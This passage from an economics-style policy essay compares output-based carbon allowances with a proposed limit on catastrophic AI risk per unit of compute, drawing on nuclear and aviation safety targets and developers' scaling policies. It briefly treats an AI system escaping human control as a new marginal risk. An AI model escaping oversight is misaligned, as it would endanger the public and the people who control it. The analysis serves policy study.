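If foreign plants are dirtier than domestic ones, the subsidy in the standard prevents most of the damage from leakage. The border charge does better, because buyers pay for the remaining emissions and buy less. If foreign plants are cleaner, both policies lead to higher world emissions than the tax alone.

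In general, subsidizing domestic output lowers world emissions when

share of the extra output that replaces foreign output × foreign intensity > domestic intensity

If emissions per unit of output are 0.6 at home and 1 abroad, total emissions fall only if more than 60 percent of the extra home output replaces foreign output. The argument therefore holds only if foreign producers emit more per unit and their goods are close substitutes for domestic ones.

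*Comparing Policies to Combat Emissions Leakage* (Fischer and Fox, 2009) compares four policies: a charge on imports, a rebate for exports, both together, and an output-based rebate for all domestic production. Fischer and Fox found that none of them necessarily reduces global emissions, because bringing production home also increases domestic emissions. In their simulations of energy-intensive industries in the United States, Canada and Europe, combining the import charge with the export rebate usually worked best. Output-based rebates achieved many of the same gains, and can work better than border measures when trade law restricts charges on imports. They also help exporters, which an import charge alone does not. The European Union began charging importers for carbon in January 2026 without a rebate for exports, according to *Carbon tariffs, emissions leakage, and production relocation*.

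The argument is weak for electricity, the first industry in China's national market. Fischer and Fox advise against rebates for energy producers because cheap energy gives customers less reason to save it. They later simulated the American economy in *On the Scope for Output-Based Rebating in Climate Policy* (2010) and found that rebates for industries exposed to foreign competition could do better than auctioning the allowances and using the revenue to cut taxes. Rebates for electricity tended to do worse than auctioning with tax cuts, but could do better than giving away a fixed number of allowances.

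Leakage also matters less once trading partners price carbon. If two countries each subsidize production to protect their factories from the other's competition, neither gains customers, and output in both falls much less than it would under a carbon price alone.

### Taxes and market power

An output subsidy does less harm, and may do good, where output is already too low. Taxes on wages discourage people from working, and a carbon price discourages them further by raising prices, which reduces what their wages can buy. The subsidy limits the price rise. Fischer and Fox (2005) found in *Output-Based Allocation of Emissions Permits for Mitigating Tax and Trade Interactions* that it can therefore make society better off than a fixed free allocation of permits would.

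The result depended on how the government divided allowances among industries. Dividing them by value added, roughly an industry's sales minus what it buys from other firms, worked almost as well as auctioning them and using the revenue to cut taxes. Dividing them by past emissions supported the most polluting industries, which reduced leakage more but cost more. Auctioning with tax cuts did best, so a government that can do both has little need of the subsidy for this purpose. Goulder and colleagues estimate that existing taxes in China offset nearly all of the subsidy's extra cost at first, but not by 2030.

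Output can also be too low because a firm has market power. Suppose a monopolist makes the product in the example and buys allowances at $40 in a much larger market. Without free allowances, it would sell 59 units at $141, half of what competing firms would sell. With a benchmark of 0.6, it receives $24 in allowances for each unit, so it sells 71 units at $129. The 12 extra units are worth $636 more to buyers than they cost, counting the harm from emissions as a cost. In the competitive industry, the subsidy caused a net loss of $288.

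But the size of the subsidy depends on the allowance price and the benchmark, and neither measures market power. Here the subsidy closes only a fifth of the monopolist's shortfall in output. A competitive industry with the same benchmark would receive the same subsidy per unit, even though it has no shortfall to correct.

### Limits that grow with the economy

If a government could predict growth perfectly, it could set an absolute cap and an intensity limit that allowed the same emissions. Ellerman and Sue Wing (2003) argue in *Absolute versus intensity-based emission caps* that the two would then have identical effects, and that they differ only when the future is uncertain. Their paper considers national limits tied to gross domestic product (GDP). No single firm can noticeably increase GDP, so such a limit can grow with the economy without subsidizing each firm's output.

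Suppose a country expects to emit 100 million tonnes and wants to cut 10 million. It could cap emissions at 90 million or limit emissions intensity to 10 percent below the expected level. If the economy and its emissions turn out 10 percent larger than expected, the cap requires a cut of 20 million tonnes and the intensity limit a cut of 11 million. If both turn out 10 percent smaller, the cap requires no cut and the intensity limit still requires 9 million. According to *Do Intensity Targets Control Uncertainty Better than Quotas?*, Jotzo and Pezzey showed in 2004 that a well-calibrated intensity target leaves less uncertainty about the size of the cut than a cap does.

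This works only if emissions rise and fall with GDP. If emissions were 100 million tonnes in either case, the intensity limit would require a cut of 1 million in the larger economy and 19 million in the smaller one. Newell and Pizer, in *Indexed regulation*, derive a condition for when a limit tied to an index such as GDP does better than a fixed one. It is approximately

uncertainty of the index ÷ uncertainty of the best emissions level < 2 × correlation between them

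Both uncertainties are expressed as percentages of the expected value. The best emissions level is the one a government would choose if it knew in advance how costs and growth would turn out. If GDP typically differs from its forecast by 4 percent and the best emissions level by 5 percent, the correlation between them must be above 0.4 for a limit per unit of output to do better than a fixed limit. Newell and Pizer found that countries differ too much for either kind of limit to be better everywhere.

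Giving firms allowances in proportion to output also makes the total rise and fall with production, and Meunier, Montero and Ponssard (2016), in *Output-based allocations in pollution markets with uncertainty and self-selection*, show that this can be worthwhile despite the subsidy. Suppose a boom and a slump are equally likely, and each allowance permits one tonne of emissions, which does $40 of harm. Under a fixed cap, an industry makes 120 units in the boom, when allowances cost $60, and 80 units in the slump, when they cost $20. The regulator then adds one allowance per 100 units of output. In the boom this creates 1.2 allowances, each worth $20 more to firms than the harm it permits, for a gain of $24. In the slump it creates 0.8 allowances, each worth $20 less than the harm, for a loss of $16. The average gain is $4, and a subsidy this small barely distorts output.

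The gain depends on output and the allowance price rising together. If allowances become expensive because cutting emissions has become harder, firms may produce less, and they would then receive the extra allowances mostly when allowances are cheapest. Meunier and colleagues also find that industries with less predictable markets should get more output-based allowances, which gives every industry a reason to exaggerate how unpredictable its market is. To address this, they propose letting industries choose between more output-based allowances and more fixed ones.

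Kellogg reaches a similar conclusion in *Output and Attribute-Based Carbon Regulation Under Uncertainty*, assuming that each extra tonne of emissions does about the same harm. An intensity standard may do better than a fixed limit for electricity, but the best rule for cars would probably depend much less on mileage or vehicle size than current rules do. Uncertainty can therefore justify some subsidy, but not necessarily as much as governments give.

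### Making the rule acceptable

Firms resist a rule less if it lets them grow. *Competitiveness, Emissions Leakage, and Climate Policy* (Fischer and Morgenstern, 2009) discusses the fear of losing business to foreign competitors, which has been an obstacle to climate policy in the United States. Sweden based the refund of its nitrogen oxide charge on output to help industry accept the charge, according to Meunier and colleagues.

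A fixed number of free allowances would also compensate a plant's owners without subsidizing production. But it would do little for workers or customers, because the owners would still gain by producing less and selling the spare allowances. A government that cares mainly about jobs and prices therefore has a reason to prefer the output subsidy.

If the only alternative is no rule, the subsidy is a small drawback. In the one-product example, the standard still achieved five-sixths of the available gain. But firms may build plants that depend on the subsidy and then fight to keep it. Fischer and Fox advise governments to consider from the start how they will phase out such special treatment.

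### Would careful AI developers lose ground to careless ones?

AI developers already make a version of the leakage argument. In 2023 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, committed to pause development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes. It dropped that commitment in February 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) says that if one developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". An Anthropic executive told TIME that unilateral commitments didn't make sense if competitors were "blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

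Anthropic now promises to delay in two situations, both involving models that could dramatically speed up research. If it has such a model and clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument, it will wait until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs. It makes no promise to delay if a careless rival is close behind. The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* adds that the company would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases.

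Supporters and critics disagree about how much changed. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post by an Anthropic employee, points out that earlier versions already allowed the company to revise key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic abandoned a commitment not to go ahead when that would be dangerous, which he treats as a matter of trust.

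The policy also lets Anthropic justify going ahead partly by arguing that other companies' models pose unavoidable risks. If this argument plays a major role, the board and an independent trust must approve the decision. But every developer can make the same argument. Each may be right that its own pause would change little, while their combined risk remains high.

The condition for an output subsidy to lower total risk is the same as for steel. If a careful developer's models cause half as much risk per unit as a rival's, more than half of its extra output must replace the rival's. Leading models do seem to be close substitutes. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says that American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart" (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*).

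But a better AI model can also push rivals to move faster, which an extra tonne of steel rarely does. Amodei (2026) concedes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that being ahead "accelerates the field". If a careful developer's growth leads its rivals to build more, subsidizing that developer raises total risk, however careful it is.

Amodei also describes the opposite effect, which he calls a "Race to the Top". Other companies can adopt the safety techniques that Anthropic publishes, and they become more interested in a safety practice when job candidates say they chose Anthropic because of it. This would reduce rivals' risk per unit. He says it works best for a leading company but works somewhat for others too, so it offers only limited support for making a careful developer bigger. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic also draws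 its rivals into a race to superintelligence, and that its safety practices are too weak to justify this.

An output subsidy would also go to every developer under the rule, careful or not, so it would protect them only from competitors outside the rule. If an American law covered all American developers, those competitors would mainly be abroad. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues that making the risk very small would probably require an international agreement, because it would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead over China.

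Amodei wants the United States to seek such coordination while keeping its export controls. Like a border charge, export controls on AI chips make foreign production more expensive without subsidizing production at home. Blocking foreign models at the border would protect domestic companies' sales, but a catastrophe caused by a model used elsewhere could still reach the country.

Developers have begun to slow down despite the competition. In September 2026 the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace (Berkowitz 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models that month, and in November Anthropic postponed the start of training its next generation by at least six weeks. Both acknowledged the competitive disadvantage (Lotz 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). These delays are too short to show whether rivals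 would take the place of a developer that paused for a long time. In Lifland's model, Anthropic's six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, which he considers a slight underestimate.

### Uncaptured benefits and political support

Amodei, who runs a company that sells AI, expects it to bring great benefits in medicine, science and poverty reduction. He could be right, but a large benefit alone wouldn't justify a subsidy, because customers already pay for much of what they gain. Companies supply too little only if other people benefit without paying, for example when scientists build on a discovery made with AI, or if the companies use market power to keep prices high.

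Even then, risk allowances would be a clumsy way to encourage useful work. If a regulator gave them out per calculation, a company would get as many for generating advertisements as for doing drug research with the same amount of computing. A government that wanted more drug research could pay for it directly.

It is less clear that AI companies need a subsidy to accept regulation. Amodei has asked Congress for a law limiting how fast companies can use new models to build better ones. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, have proposed limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence, according to Lotz. Their companies might still fight a binding limit once it began to drive away customers. A limit per unit would probably meet less resistance than an absolute cap, but the evidence for that comes from pollution policy.

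### Flexible limits when harm is permanent

Growth in AI is hard to predict, so a fixed limit on total risk could be needlessly strict or have no effect. If regulators could measure each developer's contribution to the probability of catastrophe, each small addition to that probability would do about the same expected harm, much as each tonne of carbon dioxide does. The case for a flexible limit on carbon emissions might then apply to AI risk too.

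It would fail if AI became more dangerous per unit during a boom, when companies have less time to test models and improve safeguards. In the earlier example, suppose an allowance permits $70 of harm in the boom and $10 in the slump, which still averages $40. The 1.2 extra allowances in the boom cause a net loss of $12 and the 0.8 in the slump bring a gain of $8, so the average gain of $4 becomes an average loss of $2. Amodei wants companies to slow down partly because progress has sped up, but a limit that rose with activity would loosen then.

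A regulator who issues too many carbon allowances in one year can issue fewer in the next, and one year's emissions add only a little to the carbon dioxide already in the air. After an AI catastrophe, a stricter limit might come too late to help. If a limit is too strict, the regulator can raise it, although some losses from the delay would be permanent, such as the deaths of patients a new drug could have saved. When the possible catastrophe is much worse than those losses, uncertainty is a reason to start with a low limit and raise it as evidence of safety accumulates, instead of letting it rise automatically with output.

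## Can catastrophic AI risk be stated as a rate and added up?

A regulator calculating a coal plant's carbon intensity can usually work out its emissions from the amount of coal it burned. Calculating a risk intensity for AI would require the probability of an event that has never happened. Researchers have begun to estimate such probabilities, and the nuclear and aviation industries have worked with similar ones for decades.

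### Estimates of catastrophic AI risk

Most existing limits apply to things that are easier to observe than risk. A compute threshold applies to models trained with more than a certain number of calculations. A capability threshold applies once a model can do something dangerous, such as help someone make a biological weapon. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) discuss limits on risk itself, under which a company might, for example, refuse to release a model that raises the chance of terrorists acquiring a biological weapon by more than 0.01 percentage points. They consider such limits better in principle but too hard to check. They therefore recommend that companies use risk limits to help choose capability thresholds, and then base decisions mainly on those thresholds.

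*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) points out that developers' safety frameworks set thresholds for what models can do, not for the resulting risk. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have also begun to use safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe in a particular setting. It is hard to show with such an argument that the probability of harm is small. If the argument depends on ten independent claims and each is 99 percent certain, the conclusion is only about 90 percent certain.

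Murray and colleagues propose a more direct method. For deliberate misuse, they multiply four factors:

annual harm = number of attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance of success × damage per success

Suppose 100 criminal groups each attempt two attacks a year, 1 percent of attacks succeed, and each success does $500 million of damage. The expected harm is $1 billion a year. If an AI model leads each group to attempt three attacks a year and raises the success rate to 1.5 percent, the expected harm rises to $2.25 billion a year.

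Data on these factors are scarce, so the researchers ask experts for a most likely value and a range for each. They begin with attackers who use little or no AI, then ask how a model with a given score on a capability test would change each factor. They draw values at random from the ranges many times to show how uncertain the result is. So far they have tested the method mainly on cyberattacks.

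Because few people know both AI and the relevant kind of attack, the researchers also tried using language models as experts. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) reports that, in one ransomware scenario, the language models' probabilities were within 6 percent of the human experts' on average. But they tended to match the lower, more cautious human estimates, so the total may be too low. Errors in the same direction also compound when factors are multiplied. If five factors are each 10 percent too low, their product is 41 percent too low. The human experts thought risk would rise steadily as AI became able to do harder tasks, but the language models' estimates sometimes fell. If allowances were based on such estimates, a developer could need fewer of them after making its model more capable.

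### Why nobody can meter the risk

*Dark Speculation* (2025) notes that AI researchers have no agreed standard for quantifying catastrophic risk, whereas climate scientists can measure temperatures and sea levels. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, still described a "critical need" for methods that connect what a model can do to the harm that results.

Definitions of catastrophe vary. OpenAI's definition of severe harm starts at thousands of deaths, whereas *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) gives several million deaths as an example. Estimates made under these two definitions can't be added together.

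Experience won't soon show how large the annual risk of an AI catastrophe is. Showing with 95 percent confidence that it is below 0.1 percent would take about 3,000 years without a catastrophe. Ten such years would rule out only annual risks above about 26 percent. Koessler and colleagues add that experts have a poor understanding of why AI systems fail and may overlook some dangers entirely. The relevant information is also split between companies, which know what their models can do, and governments, which know more about terrorists and society's weak points.

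The company would also have a reason to estimate low. The refineries that overstated their petrol output had to report false figures, but an AI developer could choose optimistic assumptions. Koessler and colleagues suggest having outside assessors each work on only one part of the problem. One might estimate how much a model helps with designing a biological weapon, and another how much it helps with releasing it. This makes the final number harder to manipulate, but it doesn't make the individual estimates accurate.

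### Added risk and total risk

Absolute risk is the whole probability of a harm, and marginal risk is the part a model adds to what already exists. Cyberattacks happened before AI, so Koessler and colleagues recommend limiting how much a model increases that kind of risk. They want the increase stated as an absolute amount rather than a percentage, because 5 percent more deaths from heart attacks would be far worse than 5 percent more deaths from shark attacks. An AI system escaping human control would be a new danger, so all of that risk is marginal.

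Marginal risks don't necessarily add up to the total increase in risk. Suppose the annual chance of a biological attack is 1 percent without AI, and two companies sell equally helpful models. Either model alone would raise the chance to 2 percent. With both available, the chance would still be 2 percent, because an attacker needs only one.

| Each model compared with | Risk added by each model | Sum for both | Actual increase |
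|---|---|---|---|
| A world without AI | 1 point | 2 points | 1 point |
| A world that already has the rival's model | 0 points | 0 points | 1 point |

If a regulator made the second comparison, neither company would need any allowances. Koessler and colleagues don't decide which baseline is right, but warn that each company might behave recklessly partly because it expects its competitors to. A regulator could split the added point equally between the two companies. The shares would add up correctly, but each company's share would shrink whenever another rival appeared.

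### How risks add up

For small, independent risks, the total is approximately

total risk = sum of (risk per unit × number of units)

A 0.1 percent annual probability of catastrophe, held for ten years, gives a total probability of about 1 percent. If activity grows by half each year and risk per unit stays the same, the annual probability grows by half each year too, and the ten-year total is about 11 percent. About a third of that comes from the last year.

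If better safeguards cut risk per unit by 20 percent a year during that growth, each unit carries 87 percent less risk in the tenth year than in the first. The total risk over the ten years is still about 2.6 percent, more than twice what it would have been with no growth and no improvement.

Larger probabilities need a different calculation, because two independent risks of 50 percent make 75 percent, not 100. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) adds up hazard, the rate at which catastrophe threatens at each moment, and converts the sum into a probability at the end:

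probability of catastrophe = 1 − e^(−cumulative hazard)

A 50 percent risk is a cumulative hazard of 0.69. Two such risks add up to a hazard of 1.39, which converts to a 75 percent risk. Because hazards can be added this way, a regulator issuing AI allowances would do better to measure them in hazard than in probability.

Regulators already add some risks. Koessler and colleagues describe how American rocket launches once had separate limits of 30 in a million each for explosive debris, toxic gas and blast. The rules now set one limit of 100 in a million for all three, close to the sum of the old limits. An operator can accept more risk from debris if it reduces the risk from gas, much as firms under a cap can trade emissions.

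### When the sum is wrong

Adding the risks overstates the chance of at least one catastrophe when several of them share a cause. The ten developers in the earlier example each have an annual risk of 0.1 percent, which adds up to 1 percent. If they all relied on one safety technique that either works for all of them or fails for all of them, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 0.1 percent a year. But several catastrophes could then happen at once, just as one tsunami in 2011 led to core damage in three reactors at Fukushima.

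Within a single company, the risk can be much higher than it looks if several safeguards can fail from the same cause. Three safeguards that each fail 1 percent of the time would all fail together one time in a million if their failures were independent. If a single trick defeats all three one time in a thousand, the risk is about a thousand times higher. Murray and colleagues warn that simple ways of combining safety arguments often assume independence. They also note that a capability can look harmless alone but become dangerous when combined with another, and adding up separate estimates would miss this.

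Adding up risk over all activity is especially misleading if the danger comes mainly from the most capable model. Someone planning a biological attack would choose the most helpful model available, and a thousand weaker ones would add little. Suppose a developer sells one model that carries an annual risk of 1 percent and others that are harmless. If it doubles its total number of tasks by selling more of the harmless models, its risk per task halves but nobody is safer. Fuel companies could lower their average emissions per unit in the same way by selling more of the cleaner fuel, but the cleaner fuel sometimes replaced the dirty one.

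### Nuclear reactors

MIT's *The Future of Nuclear Power* (2003) considered a tripling of the world's nuclear capacity by 2050. By the end of 2002, American reactors had run for 2,679 reactor-years with one core damage accident, at Three Mile Island. Engineers' models, which trace how a broken pipe or a failed pump could lead to core damage, gave a lower rate of about one accident per 10,000 reactor-years. A single accident can't show which rate is right, because even at the lower rate there was a 23 percent chance of at least one accident in that many reactor-years.

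The study assumed that reactors would run for 40,000 reactor-years between 2005 and 2055:

| Core damage rate per reactor-year | Expected accidents, 2005–2055 | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2,679 (American record) | 15 | Almost 100% |
| 1 in 10,000 (engineers' models) | 4 | 98% |
| 1 in 40,000 | 1 | 63% |
| 1 in 100,000 (MIT's goal) | 0.4 | 33% |

MIT considered four accidents unacceptable and wanted no more than one, partly because more would destroy public confidence. It therefore recommended a tenfold cut in the rate, which designers of new reactors believed they could achieve. Choosing an acceptable total and then dividing it by the expected activity is a sound way to set a limit per unit. A fourfold cut would have been just enough, so the tenfold cut leaves room for error. But even at the stricter rate, more than one accident would be expected if reactors ran for more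 than 100,000 reactor-years.

Nuclear engineers can also learn from accidents that almost happen. In 2002, while the reactor at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio was shut down, inspectors found that acid had eaten a large cavity in the lid of the reactor vessel. Koessler and colleagues recommend collecting similar data on near misses in AI.

### Airliners

American aviation rules limit the most serious equipment failures to one in a billion flight hours. Commercial aircraft flew 8 million hours in 1982 and nearly 18 million in 1999, so the same limit allowed more than twice as many expected failures.

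The White House Commission on Aviation Safety and Security's *Final Report* (1997) recommended cutting the rate of fatal accidents by a factor of five within ten years. The American rate had been low but flat for two decades, and more traffic at the same rate would mean more crashes. Boeing projected that unless the global rate improved, an airliner would crash somewhere in the world almost every week by 2015.

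GAO's *Aviation Safety* (2000) estimated that fatal accidents in American commercial aviation would rise from six a year to nine by 2007 if the rate didn't change. Meeting the target of a fivefold cut in the rate would lower the total to about two a year, despite the growth in flying.

The industry came fairly close. Arkansas Online (2007) reported that the fatal accident rate fell by about 65 percent, but its figures, one fatal accident in nearly 2 million departures in 1997 and one in about 4.5 million ten years later, work out to a drop of 55 to 60 percent. The commission's starting rate was lower, at 0.3 per million departures, or about one in 3.3 million, so it probably counted different flights. If traffic grew as GAO expected, a drop of 55 to 65 percent would mean three or four fatal accidents a year instead of six.

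The Department of Transportation used flight hours as the denominator when measuring progress in aviation safety, while the Federal Aviation Administration, part of the same department, used departures. GAO preferred departures because most commercial accidents happen during takeoff and landing. If airlines switched to longer flights, accidents per hour would fall even if each takeoff and landing remained just as dangerous.

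Officials can set a limit on the total too high, just as they can a limit on the rate. For private and other non-commercial flying, they limited the total instead of the rate, aiming for no more than 350 fatal accidents in 2007, compared with 354 in 1999. They also set an interim goal of 379 a year, 7 percent more than in 1999. GAO objected that this goal gave pilots and manufacturers little reason to improve.

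### Can safety outpace growth?

The nuclear and aviation targets both depended on safety improving faster than activity grew. Aschenbrenner (2019), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, examines when this can happen across the whole economy. His model covers catastrophes that would end civilization or permanently ruin its prospects. It assumes that

annual risk = constant × consumption^ε × safety^(−β)

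Consumption here is the total amount people consume, including the products of dangerous technologies. Safety is the total output of goods and services that reduce the danger. The exponent ε measures how strongly risk rises with consumption, and the exponent β measures how strongly it falls with safety. If society devotes a fixed share of its workers and scientists to safety, consumption and safety grow at the same rate. Risk then falls towards zero if β is larger than ε, stays constant if they are equal, and grows without limit if ε is larger.

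Suppose ε is 1, β is 0.5, and both consumption and safety double. Risk per unit of consumption falls by 29 percent, but total risk rises by 41 percent. Safety would have to quadruple to keep total risk constant. If β were 2, doubling both would halve total risk.

*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) uses a milder assumption in some of its calculations: each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to the annual risk of extinction. If that risk starts at 0.1 percent and each doubling adds 0.1 percentage points, then after ten doublings consumption is about 1,000 times as large and the annual risk is 1.1 percent. Growth alone has cut the risk per unit of consumption by about 99 percent, without any work on safety, while the annual risk has become 11 times as high.

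Even a small annual risk makes catastrophe almost certain over a long enough time if it stays constant. An annual risk of 0.1 percent gives a 63 percent probability of catastrophe within 1,000 years. If that annual risk instead halves every 20 years, the probability over all future time is only about 3 percent. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) shows that long-term survival is possible only if the sum of all future risk is finite, which requires the annual risk to fall towards zero quickly enough.

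They give two conditions for this to happen when a government balances consumption against safety. First, safety measures must be effective enough that risk would fall if society spent all its gains from new technology on safety. Second, doubling people's consumption must more than halve the value to them of another dollar of consumption. A richer society then gives up a growing share of its possible consumption for safety, and risk can rise at first but eventually falls.

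This result applies to a government that responds well, but AI developers compete with one another. *The Economics of p(doom)* notes that a lack of coordination could prevent the shift towards safety. It is also unclear how productive AI safety work is. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* assumes that a month of such work cuts all later hazard by about 8 percent, but it derives that figure from a judgment about the overall risk.

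A limit on total risk differs from a limit on progress because slower growth doesn't always reduce risk. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* distinguishes state risk, which builds up for as long as developers stay at a given level of capability, from step risk, which comes from each advance. Slower research adds state risk because developers spend more months at each level. It leaves step risk the same unless safety research makes the later steps safer. In a newer version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that if any dangerous technology already exists, the growth rate that minimizes risk is typically above zero, because growth can also bring solutions and the wealth to pay for them.

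### Four tests for a denominator

The denominator should track what causes the risk. In aviation, departures do this better than flight hours. Reactor-years work well while reactors are similar, but MIT discusses small gas-cooled reactors, about four of which would replace one large plant. The same limit per reactor-year would allow the four small reactors four times as many core damage accidents as the large plant for the same electricity.

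The measure of output should be one that firms can't easily inflate. Nobody builds a reactor just to improve an accident rate, but petrol blenders earned lead credits simply by adding alcohol. Revenue is also a risky choice. Koessler and colleagues describe how maritime regulators used company revenue to measure an industry's benefits when judging how many deaths those benefits could justify. If each company's limit depended on its own revenue, a company could get a looser limit by raising its prices.

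Tradable allowances issued per unit of output subsidize output. The nuclear and aviation targets came without such allowances, so airlines earned none by adding flights. Suppose regulators had given airlines allowances for 0.3 fatal accidents per million departures, and the right to impose one expected accident cost $100 million. Each departure would have earned the airline allowances worth $30. An airline that split a long route into two short flights would have earned twice as much, although the extra takeoff and landing made the journey more dangerous. A denominator that closely tracks the danger makes safety easier to compare, but allowances based on it reward firms for the activity that causes the danger. Allowances per passenger would at least reward airlines for carrying the same people on fewer flights.

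In 2000, officials expected commercial flight hours to grow by about 4 percent a year, so cutting the accident rate by slightly less than that each year would have kept the number of accidents constant. If the denominator used for AI risk grew by half each year, the regulator would have to cut the permitted risk per unit by a third each year to keep the total risk constant, and would need estimates accurate enough to show whether developers had made the cut.

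## What would a limit on risk per unit of compute reward?

Compute is easier to measure than most of the things that make an AI model dangerous. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) points out that a developer can estimate compute before training begins, and that a cloud company can check the figure without seeing the model or its data. A developer also can't easily get under a limit by using less compute, because the same methods would then produce a less capable model.

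A few companies control most of the hardware. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, reports that Nvidia's chips provide over 60 percent of the world's AI compute, and that five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held about 71 percent of the world total at the end of 2025. China's carbon market, by comparison, covers 3,680 companies.

Lawmakers already use compute as a threshold. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses a systemic risk, so its developer must test it, reduce its risks and report serious incidents. California's 2025 law on frontier AI uses a threshold of 10^26 FLOP. Neither law limits risk per unit of compute or allows a developer more risk for using more compute.

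Heim and Koessler recommend using compute only as a first filter, followed by tests of what a model can do. More compute usually lowers a model's error in training, lower error usually means more capability, and more capability usually means more risk, but each of these relationships is imperfect. If each had a correlation of 0.8 and nothing else connected compute with risk, the correlation between compute and risk would be about 0.5. That may be good enough for choosing which models to inspect, but an allowance per FLOP would need a much stronger correlation.

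### Earning allowances with harmless computing

The following example applies the rules of a carbon scheme to AI risk. Its compute figures are realistic, but its risk figures are invented.

Suppose one allowance permits a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe in a year, and developers receive half an allowance for every 10^24 FLOP. A developer uses 10^27 FLOP to train a model with a one-in-a-thousand risk of catastrophe, which requires 1,000 allowances. The developer uses another 10^27 FLOP for inference, running harmless finished models for users.

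An even split is plausible. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI split its 2025 compute about equally between inference and research and development (R&D), which includes training. Bornstein and Bedi estimate that OpenAI uses around 10^27 FLOP a year to answer 2.5 billion prompts a day.

| Case | Training FLOP | Inference FLOP | Allowances needed | Allowances received | Risk per 10^24 FLOP |
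|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10^27 | 10^27 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.5 |
| Four times the inference | 10^27 | 4 × 10^27 | 1,000 | 2,500 | 0.2 |
| Nine times the inference, model twice as dangerous | 10^27 | 9 × 10^27 | 2,000 | 5,000 | 0.2 |
| Same model, trained with a quarter of the compute | 2.5 × 10^26 | 10^27 | 1,000 | 625 | 0.8 |

When the developer quadruples its inference, its risk intensity falls by 60 percent, although the dangerous model is as dangerous as before. The developer can sell 1,500 spare allowances to a competitor, which is then allowed to impose an extra risk of 1.5 in a thousand. In the third case, the developer has doubled its risk and still has 3,000 allowances to sell. The fuel blenders similarly earned lead credits by adding alcohol to petrol.

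Companies outside the leading laboratories could join the scheme. Epoch AI notes that the top laboratories don't use much of the world's AI compute. If other companies brought in as much compute as the laboratories and used it only for harmless work, the laboratories could double their risk per FLOP and the average would still meet the benchmark.

A developer could earn allowances without customers by running pointless calculations. Heim and Koessler (2024) estimate that a training run of 10^26 FLOP costs about $70 million, so 10^24 FLOP cost about $700,000. That much compute earns half an allowance, so this becomes profitable when the allowance price exceeds $1.4 million. Unless chips were scarce, developers would then create new allowances until the price fell back to that level. They would therefore act as if a catastrophe cost at most $1.4 trillion, however much worse it really was.

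This ceiling falls as computing gets cheaper. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that the amount of computing a dollar buys doubles every 2.1 years, which would lower the ceiling by 28 percent a year. The regulator could raise the ceiling again by lowering the benchmark.

At lower allowance prices, running pointless calculations loses money, but the subsidy still makes useful ones cheaper. At $1 million per allowance, the subsidy covers $500,000 of the $700,000 cost. If computing were the whole cost of a service and demand had an elasticity of 1, close to the short-run estimates for language models, use would rise to three and a half times its earlier level.

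### Better algorithms look worse

The last row of the table shows a developer that has found a better algorithm and trains the same model with a quarter of the compute. Its risk is unchanged, but its risk per FLOP quadruples, so it has to buy 375 allowances. A wasteful competitor that used 2 × 10^27 FLOP to train an identical model would have 500 allowances to sell.

The better algorithm cuts the cost of computing by $525 million, but at $1 million per allowance the developer loses $375 million of that, leaving a saving of $150 million. Someone who wants AI progress to slow down might welcome this penalty, because efficient algorithms let more people build dangerous models. But the rule would also penalize a developer who made a harmless model more efficient, and it would reward others for buying more chips.

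According to Epoch AI, the cost of running a language model at a fixed level of performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the level. This is partly because chips have become cheaper and partly because the same result takes fewer calculations. If the calculations per task fell tenfold and each task stayed equally dangerous, risk per FLOP would rise tenfold.

Small amounts of compute can also make a model much more dangerous. Heim and Koessler report that fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrower set of examples, usually took about 1 percent as much compute as the main training run. But fine-tuning and other later improvements could raise a model's capabilities as much as training with 5 to 20 times the compute would. A developer could therefore make a model far more capable while adding only about 1 percent to its compute and its allowances.

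Risk isn't closely tied to compute in inference either. Bornstein and Bedi estimate that an average query takes about 8 × 10^14 FLOP. A terrorist who asked a model 1,000 questions about building a biological weapon would use less than a billionth of the 10^27 FLOP in the example. Other dangerous uses, such as having an AI agent spend days breaking into a computer network, need a lot of inference. Training and inference therefore need separate treatment, and no single figure per FLOP would suit all inference.

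### Which calculations count?

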